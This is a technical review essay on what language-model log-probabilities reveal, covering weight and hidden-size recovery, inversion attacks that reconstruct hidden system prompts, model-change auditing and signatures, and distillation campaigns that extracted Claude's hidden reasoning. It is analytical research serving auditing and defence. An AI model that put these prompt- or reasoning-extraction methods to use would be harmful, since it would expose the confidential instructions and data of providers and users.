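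Khilar argues that the obstacle is partly a lack of information. In a toy network, he placed a feed-forward layer with 32 hidden units before the output matrix and gave it inputs that varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. He could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix, in certain combinations, without affecting any output. He could also add two units that cancelled each other out, so even the layer's width was impossible to determine. No algorithm can recover weights that have no effect on the outputs. It is unclear how much of a real layer is hidden this way, because real prompts produce much more varied activations than this toy does.

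Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered weights inside a feed-forward block, but with far more access, since they could feed any vector directly into the block and read its raw output. They recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows by measuring how the output curved as the input changed. The average similarity to the true directions was 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the type of network (1 would be perfect). They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied block back into the model. The resulting model gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.

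These were small image classifiers, and the attack needed 8,193 queries at a block input size of 64. The number grows with the square of that size, so at gpt-oss-20b's hidden size of 2,880 it would be about 16.6 million for each point where the attacker measures the curvature. A text API doesn't allow such queries, because customers can choose tokens but not the vectors that enter a block. An interface that let researchers insert activations into a closed model and read the results would come much closer to the conditions the attack needs.

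The low-rank pattern extends beyond single tokens. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices with one row for each prompt and columns for the model's predictions after each of many possible continuations. Matrices of much lower rank approximated them well for a wide range of open-weight models. The output matrix's shape doesn't explain this, since it constrains only one next-token prediction at a time. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed early. It describes the model's behaviour and doesn't reveal the weights of any layer.

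### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Output probabilities can also reveal the text a model has just read, including the hidden system prompt that many companies' products place before the customer's input. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct this hidden text from next-token probabilities.

An experiment with synonyms shows why this is possible. The researchers replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after the change. Further into the passage, the KL divergence between the two predictions fell towards zero because the likely next tokens were nearly the same. But many of the stored digits still differed, mostly in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. These probabilities contain information about earlier words, even though the tokens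 themselves almost never appear in the text.

For the main test, Morris and colleagues ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama 2 7B and trained a model with 222 million parameters to recover each prompt from a single list of 32,000 probabilities. It recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly. On a scale of 0 to 100, its average token-level F1 score, which measures the overlap between the recovered and true tokens, was 78, and its BLEU score, which also rewards matching word order, was 59. For the chat version of Llama 2, a similar model trained on sampled replies instead of probabilities recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of 26.

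Near misses often kept the prompt's structure but changed the names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize became one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

Asking the model for its prompt sometimes worked better than the probability method. On the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, the best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 37% of prompts exactly. On the chat version, which had instructions to keep the prompt secret, none of the requests recovered any, while the probability method recovered 23%. The probability method is therefore most useful against models that refuse such requests. It transferred only moderately well to larger models, with its F1 score falling from 78 on the 7B base model to 55 on the 13B version and 53 on the 70B version.

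The method needs almost the entire distribution, and reconstruction was poor from a short list of top tokens. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the low-rank argument to reduce this requirement. If a few thousand numbers determine the whole logit vector, the log-probabilities of a few thousand tokens contain all the information in it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that about 4,600 log-probabilities could replace the full 100,277. The smaller input let them include predictions from up to 64 successive tokens of the reply, which they did because a model may not address some part of its prompt until later in the reply.

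The table shows the share of prompts each method recovered exactly. Both methods were trained on general instructions, so the other two kinds of prompt test how well they work on prompts unlike their training data.

| Model (7B) and type of prompt | Morris and colleagues | Nazir and colleagues, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, general instructions | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, coding requests | 8.2% | 60.5% |
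| Llama 2 Chat, helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 base, general instructions | 26.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 base, coding requests | 10.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 2 base, helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | 6.3% | 35.4% |

System prompts, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the newer method had F1 scores of 38 and 34 for Llama 2 Chat, compared with 89 on general instructions. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 51 and 44. The method was also less successful on a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered 33% of general instructions exactly. It did poorly on models it hadn't trained on, and on Mistral 7B an older method that uses only text did much better.

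Morris and colleagues say the only foolproof protection is for the API to return text at a temperature of 0 and nothing else. This holds only if the API also refuses a logit bias, because their own search method can recover the probabilities from such text when users can set one. Nazir and colleagues recommend removing logit bias, which has the same drawback for honest users as before. Their method needs thousands of log-probabilities for each token, so a list of 20 is far too short.

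Short lists can still reveal other things about the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The top logits contained information about the image that was unrelated to the question, sometimes as much as a compressed form of the model's internal activations did.

Withholding probabilities doesn't fully protect a prompt either. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a method that recovers prompts from the model's text output alone, although the attacker needs white-box access to the same model. That is realistic when a developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, because an attacker can study them and collect replies from the public service.

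## Using log-probabilities to check which model an API serves

The pattern in the logits that reveals a model's output matrix also identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues found this leak in 2024, independently of Carlini's team. Unlike that team, they argued that providers should leave the leak open so that customers could use it to check which model an API serves.

Safety researchers need to check which model an API serves because an evaluation describes only the model served on the day of the test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine developers. All nine give their models versioned names and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model behind the API is the one in the safety report. Anthropic came closest, by naming the fixed version it had evaluated. DeepSeek served ten successive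 releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly an audit can go out of date. The study had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name a year later, and its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

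### A model's image

Finlayson and colleagues use the term "image" for the set of outputs a model can produce. For a model with hidden size $d$, the image is a $d$-dimensional subspace that depends only on the output matrix.

The image of the four-token model from earlier is the set of outputs whose logits satisfy "grey" − "green" = 2 × ("blue" − "clear"). The logits for "The sky is" (5, 4, 2 and 0) fit this rule, as do those for the other two prompts. The rule involves only differences, so it also holds for log-probabilities. An API output in which "blue" led "clear" by 1 and "grey" led "green" by 1.5 couldn't have come from this model, whatever the prompt.

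The outputs of a real model satisfy tens of thousands of such rules, and the rules differ between models with different output matrices. An output from one such model therefore almost never falls within the set of outputs that another can produce.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open-weight model family with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). They took one output from Pythia-70M at training step 120,000 and tried to reproduce it by combining outputs from one checkpoint at a time. This worked only with the checkpoint that had produced the output. It failed with the checkpoints just before and after, and with other Pythia models.

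Because the test is so sensitive, a company that passes off someone else's open-weight model as its own can fine-tune it slightly, and the images will no longer match. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that two models are unrelated, although a match is strong evidence that they are the same.

If an auditor records both the image and the logits for a fixed prompt, a later comparison can suggest what kind of update the provider made:

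| Logits | Image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
| Changed | Low-rank change | LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The method in the third row is a proposal, since the researchers had no efficient algorithm for recognizing such a change. The method in the first row is also hard to apply, because they found that OpenAI's API could return different logits for identical requests. An auditor who treated every difference as an update would raise frequent false alarms.

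### The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggests a hidden size in that range. The researchers instead estimated 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two. They explained the gap by noting that corrupted outputs can only add dimensions, so 504 of them would make a true size of 4,096 look like 4,600.

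This argument is weak because the researchers didn't show that any outputs were corrupted, and many models have other sizes, including OpenAI's own babbage-002. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, which the researchers use in their later work.

The researchers also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have around that many. That guess depends on their guess about the hidden size, and the total parameter count could be much larger if the model is a mixture of experts.

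### Accountability against trade secrets

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits of the leak outweigh the harms to providers. Customers can notice unannounced changes, which gives them a reason to trust a provider that makes none, and auditors can identify a model without seeing its weights. Knowing the hidden size doesn't let a competitor fully recover the output matrix or improve its own model. Full outputs make copying a model and reconstructing hidden prompts cheaper, but both were already possible.

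Providers could object that a model's architecture is a trade secret. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this concern to providers without quoting any of them, but it fits OpenAI's request that Carlini's team withhold the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues also understate what a provider loses by revealing the hidden size, which is a clue to the number of parameters.

Later work reduces this conflict because an auditor can detect a change to the model from a short list of log-probabilities for one token, without knowing the model's image (the set of outputs it can produce). An API can return that list while refusing logit bias, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such an API.

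### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an API the single letter "x", request one token and record the list of log-probabilities. They do this ten times, and another ten times at a later date. If $a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in the earlier requests, $b_i$ is its average in the later ones and $m$ is the number of different tokens seen, the difference between the two sets is

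$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i |a_i - b_i|.$$

A permutation test checks whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the 20 results into two random groups many times and counts how often the groups differ by at least $S$. Log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, so averaging is necessary.

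In tests on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, the method could detect as little as one step of full fine-tuning. LoRA updates were much harder to detect because they are smaller. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning did.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Without log-probabilities, an auditor can compare samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from an API and from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token. If $k$ is that count, the distance between the reference $P$ and the API $Q$ is

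$$\text{average } k(P, P') + \text{average } k(Q, Q') - 2 \times \text{average } k(P, Q).$$

Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but two replies from different sources agree at 10. The distance between the sources is 12 + 12 - (2 × 10) = 4. If the sources were the same model, it would be about 0.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a watermark or weights rounded to four or eight bits. Other researchers got weaker results on smaller models, where the test detected a copy rounded to eight bits less than 20% of the time (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

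A cheaper text method relies on near-ties. If one token leads another by $\delta$ in logits and all others are far behind, the API picks it at temperature $T$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, if one of two possible answers has a logit 0.01 higher than the other, its probability is 50.25%, which is almost impossible to tell from a tie. At a temperature of 0.001, the same difference gives it a probability of 99.995%. At such a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even mix of two answers into the same answer almost every time.

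*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer. To find them, the researchers send random short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keep those that produce different first tokens. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but limited numerical precision and fluctuations on the server make border inputs common enough to use. Of 131 inexpensive API endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider), 78% had at least one. To check whether a model has changed, the researchers send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with 50 earlier answers to the same prompt.

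The table compares the cost of running a complete new check every hour for a year, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The algebra exam is a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that Chauvin and colleagues used for comparison. The score for border inputs comes from a later, somewhat different set of altered models.

| Method | What the API must offer | New requests per check | AUROC | Cost per year |
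|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | 0.915 | $1.40 |
| Border inputs | Text at a temperature of 0 | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | 0.670 | $1,460 |
| Algebra exam | Text | 1,000 | 0.878 | $3,320 |

The 2025 paper gives costs one-tenth as high for the three methods it covers because it counts one new request per prompt each hour and reuses earlier ones. A version of model equality testing at temperature 0 did better than the table shows, with an AUROC of 0.88 for $67 a year.

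Checking a model with log-probabilities costs much less than using ordinary text tests, but only slightly less than using border inputs. Border inputs, however, require a temperature at or near 0 and a visible first token. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, newer Claude models reject any below 1, and hidden reasoning conceals the first token. For these models, auditors have to use ordinary text tests. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, 250 replies of 1,000 tokens each cost $12.50, so a daily check would cost about $4,600 a year.

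### What monitoring has found

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, as did endpoints from Azure and DeepInfra. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI.

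Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. The 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had only one suspected change, in Grok 4. The researchers had no independent record of actual changes to compare with their findings. Of the four providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

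The border-input method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms that in one of them, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

A shift in an API's log-probabilities shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. A harmless software upgrade can cause one. A developer could also weaken a separate safety filter without affecting the model's log-probabilities, and Abraham and Bucknall count undisclosed changes to such filters as silent updates.

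After an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the safety evaluation and look at more than its total score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice that included varying shares of subtly harmful examples. The change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it.

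### Providers that try to avoid detection

Monitoring is harder if the provider is dishonest. Cai and colleagues consider a company that charges for a large model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the provider can use a hidden prompt to make it give a false one. Analysing the style of its replies doesn't help much either. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's replies from those of a copy with rounded weights were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

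The company could also send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognize an auditor's prompts and answer those with the advertised model. A single "x" sent every hour is easy to recognize. Varied prompts would be harder to detect but cost more. A minimum output length also blocks the cheapest queries, whatever the provider's reasons for setting it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

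Some sellers seem to misstate which models they serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. On two exams, one service's replies under the names GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were statistically different from those of the official models. Passing such a test wouldn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts used.

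Auditors may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through broad bans on competitive use. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

A model's image can't prove where an output came from if someone has a reason to lie, because anyone who has extracted the image can invent new outputs that fit it. In the four-token model, a forger only has to invent outputs that obey the rule about differences.

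*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter test. Models rescale the final activation to a fixed length before the last layer, so their outputs lie on an ellipsoid. Someone who knows a model's ellipsoid can check an output by reversing the last layer and seeing whether the result has the right length. In tests on open-weight models, outputs fitted the ellipsoid of the model that produced them several orders of magnitude better than that of any other model tested.

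An outsider can't forge an output by any known method without first working out the ellipsoid, which takes far more data than finding the image. The researchers estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid for the largest model would then take thousands of years on their 64-processor setup, though they extrapolated this from much smaller cases.

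Under one proposal, developers would give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user claimed that a model had produced something harmful and the developer denied it, the third party could check the log-probabilities against the developer's ellipsoid. A user could still cheat by combining genuine outputs from different requests. The third party might catch this by using the probabilities to reconstruct the preceding text and checking whether it matched.

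*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens, without their probabilities. In the four-token model, "blue" ranks above "clear" exactly when "grey" ranks above "green", so a ranking of blue, clear, green, grey must come from another model. Real models can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. After one small update, Pythia-70M could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings tested from the old version.

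Finding an output matrix that allows a given set of rankings is provably NP-hard, but this describes the hardest cases, and typical ones could be easier. The proof also applies only to forging a matrix and does not cover forging a single output.

Full rankings have a drawback for developers too, because enough of them reveal an approximate output matrix. Carlini's team had suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, but a customer could use that list to obtain the ranking by repeatedly banning the top token. Shorter rankings are safer. For Pythia-70M, a list of between roughly 370 and 16,000 tokens identified the model without revealing its matrix. In one test on the larger Olmo 3 8B, distinguishing two versions of the model required the top 2,481 tokens.

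Commercial APIs return log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, so none currently provides enough data for these signatures. Checking a signature also requires the output matrix or the ellipsoid, which the developer of a closed model would have to share.

Providers could offer simpler evidence of which model they serve. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. A researcher who records the hash during an evaluation can request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run it. Cai and colleagues suggest addressing that problem with trusted execution environments, which are secure hardware that can certify which software it is running. Providers would have to agree to use this hardware.

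## What log-probabilities add to distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues in 2006, and the practice of training the student to match the teacher's probabilities to Hinton and colleagues in 2015. Competitors can also distil a closed model through its API. They can do this with text alone, so log-probabilities matter only as far as they make the copying cheaper or the copy better.

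### Learning from one token or from all of them

In text distillation, the student trains on the teacher's replies as if they were ordinary text. Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for the token that the teacher produced at position $t$. This is the dominant method for closed teachers, according to *SODA* (2026).

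If the teacher's probabilities $p$ are available, the student can match the whole distribution at each position. The loss is then the KL divergence introduced earlier, added up over positions:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t \sum_i p_i\,(\ln p_i - \ln q_i).$$

Take the four-token example and an untrained student that gives every token a probability of 0.25. The teacher's reply continues "The sky is" with "blue". One training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to these numbers:

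| Token | Teacher's probability | Push from the text "blue" | Push from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.702 | +0.750 | +0.452 |
| clear | 0.258 | -0.250 | +0.008 |
| grey | 0.035 | -0.250 | -0.215 |
| green | 0.005 | -0.250 | -0.245 |

Training on the text pushes "clear" down as hard as "green", although the teacher assigns "clear" about 55 times the probability. This error averages out over many replies, because some of them continue with "clear". The average push from text is exactly $p_i - q_i$, the same as the push from the probabilities. With unlimited text, both methods would therefore produce the same student, but training on log-probabilities takes fewer samples.

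Log-probabilities reduce sampling the most for rare tokens. "Green" has a probability of 0.0047, so estimating it to within 20% (one standard error) takes about 5,300 draws, of which roughly 25 would be "Green". The distribution gives this probability directly. In practice, though, a student model doesn't need thousands of draws for every prompt, because it also learns from similar prompts.

Many developers soften both distributions with a temperature $T$ and combine the two losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form as

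$$L = \alpha T^2 D\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) - (1-\alpha) \ln q(y),$$

with $T$ typically between 2 and 20 and $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "green" rises from 0.5% to 4.3%, so the student gets a stronger signal about unlikely tokens. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller training steps that softening causes.

### Measured gains, and the cost of a short list

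In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's distribution a student needs. They used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text. The loss in the table is the average of $-\ln q$ for the real next token, so lower is better.

| What the student learned from | Tokens per position | Loss |
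|---|---|---|
| Web text, no teacher | 1 | 2.81 |
| Top-k list | 12 | 2.87 |
| Top-k list | 25 | 2.82 |
| Top-k list | 50 | 2.80 |
| Top-k list | 300 | 2.76 |
| Top-k list, with the missing probability given to the real next token | 20 | 2.76 |
| Random draws from the teacher | 2.4 on average | 2.77 |
| Random draws from the teacher | 12 on average | 2.75 |
| Full distribution | All | 2.75 |

Training on the teacher's full distribution lowered the student's loss by only 0.06, enough to raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 6.0% to 6.4%. Students trained on short top-k lists did worse than students trained without a teacher.

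The harm comes from treating every token missing from the list as impossible. If $K$ is the set of listed tokens, the slope of the loss for a listed token's logit is

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in K} p_j\Big)\, q_i - p_i,$$

which reaches zero when $q_i$ equals $p_i$ divided by the total probability of the list. With k = 2 in the toy example, that total is 0.960. The student settles on 0.731 for "blue" and 0.269 for "clear", both slightly too high, and on zero for the other two. The same bias made the trained students overconfident. With 12 tokens, the average gap between a student's confidence and its accuracy was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the full distribution.

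Much of the damage from truncating the distribution is easy to repair. When Anshumann and colleagues assigned the probability missing from a 20-token list to the actual next token, the list captured 73% of the gain from the full distribution. OpenAI and several hosts of open-weight models return log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens, so that limit alone gives little protection against distillation.

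Random draws did even better than lists. They are unbiased because each token appears as often as the teacher's probability implies, and an average of 2.4 different tokens per position captured about two-thirds of the gain. These draws are ordinary samples, so a text API could in principle provide the same information. But collecting it would take repeated requests at every position of every training text, and chat APIs don't make it easy to restart a reply partway through.

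A larger run used a student of 3 billion parameters, a teacher of 8 billion and 100 billion tokens of text. The full distribution lowered the loss from 2.37 to 2.34 and raised the average score on standard tests from 55.6 to 57.5. The student that learned from a top-12 list had a much worse loss, 2.50, but still scored 56.6. A short list can therefore improve a student's abilities even though it distorts the probabilities.

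None of these comparisons isolates what log-probabilities add beyond the teacher's text, because the baseline student learned from web text. A competitor with a text API would instead learn from replies by a much stronger model. *KDFP* cites Vicuna and Alpaca, two early chat models trained on other models' text, as evidence that learning from a teacher's text alone is very effective.

### Different vocabularies and the student's own text

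Log-probabilities are also harder to use when the teacher and student divide text into tokens differently. If the teacher treats "greyish" as one token and the student splits it into "grey" and "ish", the student's probability for "grey" includes cases where the word is "greyish", while the teacher's does not. The vocabularies of Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b, for example, differ in size. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) says that conventional probability matching requires identical tokenizers and notes recent methods that try to remove this requirement. Text distillation avoids the problem because the student can split the teacher's text into its own tokens.

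The same paper discusses a second difficulty. The KL divergence above penalizes a student heavily for missing anything the teacher might write, which can overburden a small model. Some methods reverse it,

$$\sum_i q_i\,(\ln q_i - \ln p_i),$$

so that the student concentrates on what the teacher considers likely. These methods often train on text that the student wrote, since a student makes mistakes that never occur in the teacher's replies. The teacher then has to score someone else's text, which OpenAI's old echo feature allowed but its chat interface doesn't. For distillation, whether an API scores text supplied by the customer may matter as much as how many alternatives it lists.

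### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of distillation of a closed model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described further activity by seven Chinese companies.

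| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February | Over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February | Over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Up to February | Over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | September |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | September |
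| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | September |

The February post doesn't give start dates, so some of its exchanges may be older. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. Anthropic gave no totals for MiniMax's later activity or for SenseTime, which it accused of buying other users' conversations with Claude from data vendors.

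DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the accusations, either publicly or to media requests, when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by 25 June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to curb China's progress.

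Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the matter, and uses the distillation campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms, but it hasn't published the underlying records. Three US security and law enforcement agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave its account some support in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six developers, five of which Anthropic had also accused, though the agencies may have relied partly on the US companies' own data.

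Some of the agencies' details can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But they also say R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

### What the campaigns show about withholding log-probabilities

Claude's API almost certainly returned no log-probabilities during the alleged distillation. If Anthropic's account is roughly accurate, withholding them didn't prevent distillation on a very large scale or make Claude an unattractive target. The agencies' list of distilled models includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did offer log-probabilities, so the accused companies had alternatives to Claude.

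The companies mostly wanted text that log-probabilities can't replace. Anthropic says they collected written reasoning, code and long sequences of tool use. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Log-probabilities might have helped DeepSeek with one task, which was using Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek's own models could then learn from the grades. A probability for each possible grade gives a finer score than a single grade, so DeepSeek might have needed fewer requests.

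The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copying achieved. Some of the traffic was for cleaning data, testing or ordinary engineering work. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores for the accused companies' models with and without Claude's data. The case is therefore good evidence that text was worth collecting, but it provides little evidence of how much log-probabilities would have improved the result.

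### Hiding or summarizing the reasoning

Developers of closed models usually show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. This withholds valuable training material from competitors, but they can partly replace it. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning that fits a closed model's answers and summaries, and then trained student models on the result.

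A Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 16.4% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, after learning from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and 52.4% with the reconstructed reasoning. Part of that gain may have come from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open-weight model whose reasoning the researchers used to train the reconstruction model. A test with a much weaker source of reasoning better shows what came from GPT-5.4 mini. In that test, a Qwen student scored 31.6% on a set of science and mathematics exam questions after learning from the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% after learning from the weak model's own reasoning.

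Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that students trained directly on commercial models' summaries gained some ability, even without reconstruction of the full reasoning. A developer can also rewrite the full reasoning in a form that people can read but students learn less from. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), this lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 54.17 to 46.88, a difference of about two questions out of 30.

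Hidden reasoning can also leak. Anthropic reports that one company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude reproduce reasoning that the API had withheld. Attackers had edited earlier parts of conversations to extract reasoning, and Anthropic has since limited how new accounts can make such edits.

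### Detecting accounts and enforcing terms

Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, shared payment methods and large numbers of similar prompts. It blocks requests, bans accounts and can require users to verify their identity. The results so far are mixed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones Anthropic banned. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to another group. Blocking accounts can't stop a company from buying conversations someone else has already collected.

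Systems that detect distillation could also flag safety researchers. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as huge volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts. A researcher who sends one prompt 2,100 times to estimate a probability produces a similar pattern. A single request that returned log-probabilities would often provide the probability without looking suspicious, so withholding them makes honest research harder to distinguish from distillation.

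Terms of use give a developer grounds to act against violations, but they don't prevent them. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, warns customers that trying to extract raw reasoning may violate its policy and lead to slower service or suspension. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms already prohibited the campaigns it reported. The companies it accused got around both restrictions through resellers and false identities.

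### Altering outputs to spoil the training

A developer can also change the model's text so that student models learn less from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would most harm a student's training. It then raises the logits of those tokens before sampling, like a logit bias that the developer applies.

The protection also reduces the teacher's accuracy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%. Few developers would accept such a drop in the teacher's accuracy for all their customers. Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, points out that the altered reasoning also often contains visible faults, such as repeated words, which a copier can detect and filter out.

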